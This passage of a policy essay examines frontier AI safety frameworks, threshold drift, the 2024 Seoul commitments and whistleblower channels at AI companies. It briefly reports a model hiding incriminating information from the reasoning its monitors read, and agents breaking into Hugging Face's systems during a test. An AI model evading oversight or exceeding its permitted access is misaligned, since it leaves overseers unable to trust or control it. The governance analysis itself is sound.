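Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels (CCLs), the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional safeguards. Version 1.0 of its framework set CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 2.0, from February 2025, added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

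Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and that it would explicitly decide whether each risk was acceptable. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion.

If a threshold is high, a model can grow much more dangerous without triggering anything. Google DeepMind already ran early-warning tests and applied some safeguards before a model reached a CCL. Version 3.1 made this earlier response more formal by adding Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these start a "proportionate" process of assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a CCL, though "proportionate" lets the company decide how much to do. OpenAI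 had abolished its lower levels a year before.

Version 3.1 also raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. The new standard starts from Security Level 2 on the research organisation RAND's scale and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic had loosened its own requirement for protection against insiders in May 2025.

According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, an internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before a broad release. ConductAtlas also reports that some of the monitoring tools in the framework are still under development.

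### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause applies when another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
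- It will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from an unguarded model, blocking them on ChatGPT may inconvenience legitimate users without preventing many attacks. The conditions are also better than silence, because critics can examine a public acknowledgement.

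But the argument works only for dangers where one model can substitute for another, a distinction the clause does not make. It fails for misalignment, because a rival's badly guarded model doesn't make OpenAI's own model any less likely to break into a computer system.

The minimum protection required by OpenAI's clause can also fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attacks and a rival's stop 60 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 65 per cent and still meet the requirement to remain more protective. If a new rival then appeared with safeguards that stop 30 per cent, OpenAI could apply the clause again and drop to 35 per cent. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each weak release raises the existing risk and makes OpenAI's own contribution look smaller.

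A less visible provision, with no conditions attached, has the Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their known safeguards, whenever it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient without a formal adjustment or the public acknowledgement that one requires.

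Google DeepMind's approach is looser. According to ConductAtlas, the company acknowledges in its framework that security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. Google DeepMind could use this to justify doing less when acting alone, but the acknowledgement does not set out a procedure for doing so.

#### One release under both frameworks

Imagine that a rival releases a model at OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, with filters that users can easily bypass. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a model of similar ability almost ready. OpenAI would proceed as follows:

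1. It tests its own model. The rival's release does not change the threshold, so the model still counts as High.
2. It confirms that the rival's model is High and that its safeguards are weaker. The framework does not say what evidence is enough.
3. It decides what to relax. High cyber models normally require protection against theft, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI could lower the required level of any of these, but not of its biology safeguards, because the clause covers only the area in which the rival has crossed a threshold.
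4. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the overall risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from the board committee. Nobody outside the company has to agree.
5. OpenAI announces the adjustment and shares information showing that it is still more protective than the rival. The clause sets no deadline, so the announcement could come on the day of release.

Google DeepMind would start with its own levels, since a High rating on OpenAI's scale has no effect under its framework. If its model had reached a Tracked Capability Level, the company would begin the earlier assessment. If the model had reached the cyber CCL, the governance body would have to approve a safety case before a broad release. In that safety case, the company could argue that its release would add little risk because the rival's model had already made such attacks easy. The framework appears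 to set no conditions for using that argument and to have no counterpart to OpenAI's duty to announce that it has lowered its safeguards.

OpenAI's clause is more permissive than Google DeepMind's policy but easier to check. Google DeepMind has no comparable written permission, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a competitor's conduct had influenced its decisions. Anthropic's policy requires approval by the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when an argument about competitors' conduct plays a major part in a decision.

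### Acting before the evidence is certain

Developers sometimes apply a threshold's safeguards as a precaution because they cannot rule out that a model has reached it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI began strengthening its biology safeguards the following month, as its models approached the High threshold.

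The most demanding case so far concerns GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown.

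OpenAI was already dealing with a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the company's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

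On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts noticed that the browser build it attacked lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The external evidence was less clear. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that last result to argue for a High classification instead.

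In biology, Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of four tests for High capability when refusals counted as successes. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution but said laboratory trials might later change that conclusion. It is considering dropping two of the three tests on which Astra scored above the threshold, because models may have reached those tests' ceiling.

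Retiring such tests is reasonable, but without replacements the record would shrink from three crossings in four tests to one in two, even though the model was no safer. OpenAI handled the biology tests for Critical more carefully. It replaced two of them with three new ones and published Astra's results on the old tests one last time, so readers can compare models across the change. Astra stayed below the threshold on all three new tests, but OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

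### Disputes over compliance

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further safeguards backed up those refusals, and the company initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. But the system card also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. Because OpenAI has not stated what level of assurance it requires, nobody outside the company can tell what result would have prevented the release.

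Whether OpenAI followed its framework in August depends on how one reads the rule about halting development. Version 2 did not yet define the safeguards required at the Critical level, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It instead defined the stronger controls while Astra was in development, and allowed work that met them to continue. If "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, the framework required a complete halt until OpenAI had specified those controls. If only the confirmation on 1 September counts, OpenAI did more than the rule required at the time. OpenAI's practical response was substantial under either reading, but it was still deciding what safeguards to require after the alarm had been triggered.

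A dispute over an earlier model involved another ambiguity. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. A watchdog group alleged that the company had skipped required safeguards against misalignment, in breach of California's SB 53. OpenAI's framework lists those safeguards for large-scale internal use of any High cyber model, but its description of the risk refers to cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. Autonomy could be a condition for the safeguards or just part of the explanation. The plainer reading is that the safeguards are required for every such model, because the list contains no exception.

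The coming rewrite could settle both questions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. That is a legitimate reason to add detail, and the changes announced so far make the safeguards stricter. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice. But a company that rewrites a threshold just after a model has crossed it could also raise it, so the old and new definitions of Critical will be worth comparing closely.

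### A proposed common yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed that developers agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This remains a proposal, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that it leaves open both the exact thresholds and what a developer would have to show.

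One suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words or word fragments, if the model gave probability *pᵢ* to each one that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Suppose a model gives the next three words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. This is the same perplexity as choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

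A perplexity limit, like a compute threshold, would leave little room for dispute. If companies used the same text and the same units, they could also compare successive models over many years. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its model became more dangerous. Perplexity seems better suited to tracking progress between model generations than to serving alone as an alarm threshold.

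## The 2024 Seoul commitments and what companies did afterwards

The OpenAI leaders' proposal for limits shared by all developers had a precedent. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and to stop if they could not keep risks below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already done so.

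### What the companies promised

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax joined later. The UK government last added names to its official page (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

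An archived copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered promises. In the ones that matter most here, the companies undertook to:

- set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples
- assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and monitor how close it is to doing so
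- develop and deploy a model further only if the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy it at all
- report publicly on how they keep these promises, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit
- explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

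The promise to stop is stricter than much of what companies later wrote. It covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue. OpenAI's clause on competitors and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite are both in tension with the promise, but neither clearly breaches it, because each company defines its own thresholds and may base them on almost any "relevant risk factors".

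### What the text left open

The companies did not agree on a common threshold. They were to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody outside a company had to approve its thresholds or check its results, and the text contains no penalty. The text states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do so.

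The commitments do not forbid a company from loosening a threshold later. The companies said their approaches "may evolve" and promised to publish their reasons for any changes. Those reasons need not concern the danger, so a company could cite competition and still comply. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it dropped its commitment to pause. Zhu's comparison of framework versions suggests that developers do poorly at even this modest duty to explain changes.

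What counts as frontier AI also changes as the leading models improve, because the commitments define it as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company a year behind the leaders could therefore argue that its new model falls outside the commitments, even if the model is as capable as one that crossed a leading company's alarm threshold the year before.

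Governments had meant to fill part of the gap themselves. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries at Seoul aimed to develop proposals on severe risks with companies and researchers, for discussion before the summit in France.

### Who published a framework

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories when the deadline passed. According to the summary of the results in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025) gave six companies an F, and no company scored higher than Anthropic's B-. It found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

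The AI analyst Peter Wildeford was more pleased. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he applauded Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI for publishing new commitments shortly before the summit and called this a sign that voluntary promises were working. But he also noticed that Mistral, a French company celebrated at the summit, had published nothing and that hardly anyone seemed to care. Wildeford's praise was based on whether companies had published commitments. The Midas Project also graded the content, and it listed Meta and xAI among the companies that had not met every part of the pledge.

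By December 2025, METR had counted twelve frameworks among the twenty signatories. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise to publish a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed.

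Ten of the twelve frameworks came from the original sixteen companies. The same number had fully or partly complied by the deadline, so few companies, if any, seem to have complied late. After the summit, companies that had published nothing had little reason to start.

### How the frameworks score

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It scores all twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", and two others checked the results for consistency.

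Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, and they acknowledge that older industries have had decades to develop such practices. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, and that score is a better guide to what is feasible.

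Several of the weakest items bear directly on drift:

- Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit makes a later weakening visible, which words such as "severe" or "acceptable" do not.
- No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.
- Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

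The researchers also found commitments that had weakened between versions without clear justification, and several companies that measure their risk against competitors' models.

The study covers companies' written frameworks and not their practices. A company with good practices scores badly if its document has little detail, and a company can score well for having thresholds even if it sets them far too high. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for each score, so readers can check whether the scores were generous.

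*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight promises from 2023, the year before the Seoul commitments. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent. That figure may understate what companies do, because they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. But the secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether they keep the promise.

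The table combines SaferAI's scores with METR's comparison of the nine frameworks that followed Seoul.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for holding back a release | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
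| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Among the newer frameworks, only those of G42, Meta and Microsoft have all three elements. Counting the three older frameworks, six of the twenty signatories had all three in December 2025. Two months later, Anthropic gave up most of its promise to halt. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, so a framework without a capability threshold may not breach the commitments. Leaving out a condition for stopping is harder to excuse, because the companies had promised to stop both development and deployment if they could not control the risk.

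A company can also set thresholds that are still able to drift. Meta's thresholds depend on what a model would "uniquely enable" an attacker to do. If Meta compares its model with others already on the market, rather than with a world without advanced AI, rivals' releases can raise the threshold.

### Magic and Cohere

Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, has one of the most measurable policies. The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that replicate themselves and, potentially, help with biological weapons. For each, it describes a level of ability that would require strong safeguards. Magic relies heavily on benchmark scores, which leave less to judgement than the overall assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic. It promises to develop detailed tests for the four dangers before it deploys a frontier coding model.

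Magic reserves the right to "update this threshold upward over time", but attaches conditions. It expects to raise the threshold if public evidence emerges that models beyond it can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. The board must approve the change, with input from outside security and safety advisers. Of the update clauses that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, Magic's comes closest to requiring evidence about the danger itself.

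Magic may also replace the benchmarks, but the clause doesn't specify what evidence would justify doing so. Using a harder benchmark with the same passing score would raise the threshold. The advisers can object to a change but cannot block it.

Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, wrote a framework that deals mainly with risks to its customers, such as malware, discriminatory results and insecure code. METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for holding back a release or halting development. Cohere explicitly leaves out nuclear and radiological risks, as well as models that act or replicate on their own. It argues that studies of these dangers are immature and often lack a clear account of how the harm would occur.

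This argument has some merit, since the evidence was thin and a company whose models trail the frontier may never build one that could do such things. But the signatories had promised to say in advance what they would find intolerable, and they could do that without proof that the danger was near. A conditional threshold places little burden on a company if the condition never arises. Cohere's framework contains no alarm threshold that could drift, so if a future Cohere model did show dangerous abilities, the company's staff would have to decide what counts as too dangerous after building it.

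SaferAI's total score for Magic is only three points higher than its total for Cohere. A measurable trigger has little effect on a total based on 65 criteria, so these totals are a poor guide to how well a framework would resist drift.

### The thresholds xAI removed

Elon Musk's company xAI included specific, measurable capability thresholds in its draft framework and then dropped them. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence and add that xAI released the model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results.

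xAI could reply that a draft binds nobody, which is true. The order of events is still what one would expect from drift: a model passed the threshold, and the threshold then disappeared. METR counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds because the final framework mentions "quantitative thresholds" that the company "may utilize". That is a generous reading, and it shows how a tally of frameworks can stay the same while their content weakens.

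### Later summits and newer pledges

Before the Paris summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* said that the credibility of the summit series depended on fulfilling the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, and asked for progress updates on the frameworks. The summit's final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, mentions the commitments only in the words "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". It contains no thresholds and does not list who had met the deadline that expired that week. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that the organisers had ignored the Seoul promises entirely. Britain, which had announced the commitments with South Korea, refused to sign the statement, as did the United States.

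A year later in New Delhi, leading developers signed new commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Both are useful, but neither concerns a threshold. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that these commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

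Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticises the separate declaration by 88 countries and organisations for not setting up any way to track voluntary commitments. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) also found no means of enforcement, and looked to the United Nations dialogue in Geneva to provide measurable indicators.

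Two more pledges followed in 2026. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). All six had already signed the Seoul commitments, but a company can join a new pledge without a review of how it kept the last one. In early December, several of them also agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible development, which LaCasse traces to a meeting with King Charles III (*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

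The Seoul text did not assign anyone to track compliance, and nonprofits have done most of the tracking. METR lists and compares the frameworks, and the Midas Project graded them at the deadline. SaferAI says it will keep its scoring method fixed so that readers can compare successive versions of a framework. This could provide a baseline for tracking changes in the documents, but not in the models or in what companies do with them.

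### Did Seoul spread a form that laws could use?

Defenders of the commitments can point out that three companies had frameworks before Seoul and twelve had them by the end of 2025. Four large companies published theirs shortly before the deadline, which suggests that the date and the public promise mattered. Lawmakers then built on these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds, and the EU's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers.

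It is less certain how much of this the Seoul commitments caused. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted it before the summit, so lawmakers could have copied it from them. The summit probably contributed by making the idea look normal. Once Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had written frameworks, a company could hardly tell a legislature that writing one was impossible.

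Companies also adopted safety plans more readily than they gave them substance. In May 2024 the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* warned that people noticed which companies had a plan but paid almost no attention to what the plans said. Cohere's framework and xAI's revision support this. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies still lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking it to what a model can do.

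SB 53 and the EU code add some of what the companies had left out by requiring a developer to explain changes to its framework. This turns the weakest of the Seoul promises into an external requirement. But a law that relies on companies' own frameworks can also give them a reason to be vague. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a violation is easier to prove against a company with a firm threshold than against one that has promised to act "as appropriate".

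## Channels for staff to report noncompliance

California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the state first has to learn of the breach, and often only the developer's staff know about it. Similarly, the NASA officials who approved Challenger's last launch didn't know the recent history of the O-rings. A channel that carried warnings past middle managers might have helped, but only if someone still thought the O-ring damage was worth reporting.

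### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic set up its channel in 2024. According to *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, employees could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer their concerns about how the company carried out the policy. Commenters on the post urged Anthropic to publish the rules or have an outside auditor assess them.

Anthropic published the rules in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders at AI companies, described them in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025):

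- Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but research partners, such as organisations that evaluate its models, also seem able to use it.
- It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published.
- Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service.
- Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's President if they concern the officer.
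- Anthropic treats raising a concern internally as legally protected from retaliation. AIWI wanted to know which law it had in mind.
- The company promises to check that it follows the policy, through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. AIWI knew of no other frontier developer that had promised this.

AIWI also praised Anthropic for publishing its rules without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The praise is a little generous because SB 53 would require large developers to run an anonymous channel from 1 January, though not to publish their rules.

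Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. It says it added reporting channels, aligned the text with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and gave employees a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. The informal inquiries may matter most for preventing drift, because someone who has partly got used to an odd result will probably find it easier to ask a question than to accuse a colleague.

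### One report from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic discovers that the company released a model without running a biology test. The policy does not name the test, but the latest Risk Report described it as normal practice, so the company had to run it or report the deviation.

An employee who is unsure whether an omission is a breach might start by asking about it informally. Anthropic might reply that it will disclose the omission in its next Risk Report, which could be months away. That would comply with the policy, so a channel limited to noncompliance would no longer apply.

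An employee who suspects that the company will keep quiet about a missing test can file a report, with or without her name. In an early version of the system, staff could report from a private device, even after leaving the company, and received a random password to log back in and answer questions. But if only three people knew about the missing test, anonymity gives her little protection, and she has to rely on the promise not to retaliate.

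A staff member's report of noncompliance goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have approved the release in question. If the staff member says that he approved it, the report goes instead to the President, who is also a senior executive of the company.

If an employee whose job is covered by SB 53 reports a concern, the company must update them every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the disclosure and its response with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the employee has accused. The employee can contact the state Attorney General's hotline at any point.

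### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it from three pages to thirteen on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The new version lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework first among its example safety concerns. Staff can also report weak safeguards, gaps in launch processes or new risks from a model's abilities, even if nobody has broken a rule.

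OpenAI could handle the engineer's report in one of two ways, depending on whether the omission looks intentional. The company treats an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the omission looks more like a mistake or a judgement call, the Compliance team reviews it with experts and may pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. This review has no deadline and is "not considered a formal investigation".

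The review is supposed to establish whether the right people made the decision with sufficient information. Under the policy, staff who disagree with a decision are also asked to consider whether it rested on good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. These questions are reasonable in an ordinary disagreement but a poor way to catch normalization of deviance. On Vaughan's account, NASA's managers could have answered yes to most of them. If the Safety Advisory Group made the disputed judgement, Compliance could also send the concern straight back to it.

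In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the complaint about OpenAI's older system was that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Compliance now has the central role. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer and finds that it at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. But AIWI could not find several things that SB 53 requires, including monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. It also criticised the policy for offering no appeal, leaving Compliance's independence unclear and providing no reporting on how well the system works.

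OpenAI replied that it had begun the revision before it received AIWI's findings, which doesn't answer the criticisms of the new text. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of what the text omits, but an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on what OpenAI has promised in writing.

Other developers have published less. In its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google pointed to its public code of conduct and said several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. In December 2025, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral as having published no whistleblowing policy, or only fragments of one.

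### Agreements not to criticise

A reporting channel does little good if staff have signed away the right to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts his equity at roughly $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

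After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in severance agreements, began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks, create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism and not retaliate against people who share risk-related information. In a later Future of Life Institute index cited by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), only Anthropic got full marks for stating that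 its agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, while Meta and xAI scored zero.

### What the law protects

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from gagging or punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the law's safety rules or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who sues only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report.

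California's AI law defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, from Tech Policy Press, criticizes the law for not providing for compensatory or punitive damages.

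The narrow definition does less harm when someone has broken a rule, because California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break the framework it publishes under the act, so an engineer in another department could also report the skipped test if that framework required it. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that section 1102.5 leaves out contractors, who often do safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The section also does not protect employees who warn about a danger that breaks no law.

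In the EU, the AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can ask follow-up questions through its inbox. Those who may use it include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Legal protection against retaliation was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), so anonymity was a reporter's main defence for the first eight months.

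The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) showed no further action by June 2026. The bill was still pending in August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch called for changes to it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). A companion bill is before the House.

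| Measure | Who it covers | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53's safety rules |
| Section 1102.5 | All employees, but not contractors | Violations of law |
| EU tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Federal bill (not enacted) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Violations of federal law related to AI, or a danger to which the company failed to respond appropriately |

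The federal bill would override nondisclosure agreements and award double back pay. AIWI and a partner organisation support it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), but point out that it ignores breaches of state law, which is the source of the duty to follow a safety framework. They also want to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately, because a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. The Challenger O-rings show why this matters for drift, since NASA and Thiokol had answered every warning with an analysis, a test or a new procedure, and could have cited all of these as responses.

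### The record so far

No frontier developer publishes regular figures on how many reports its channel receives, how many it upholds or what happens to the people who made them. AIWI notes that Anthropic shared some information informally in a review with METR. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 1 January 2027. These will include only the covered-employee reports that the office has reviewed, so they will leave out concerns that stay inside a company.

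Evidence from other industries gives insiders reason to be cautious about reporting internally. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95 per cent of those in documented retaliation cases. These are different groups, so the figures do not measure the odds of retaliation, and a company is unlikely to retaliate against someone it doesn't know about. Still, some AI staff evidently prefer other routes. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

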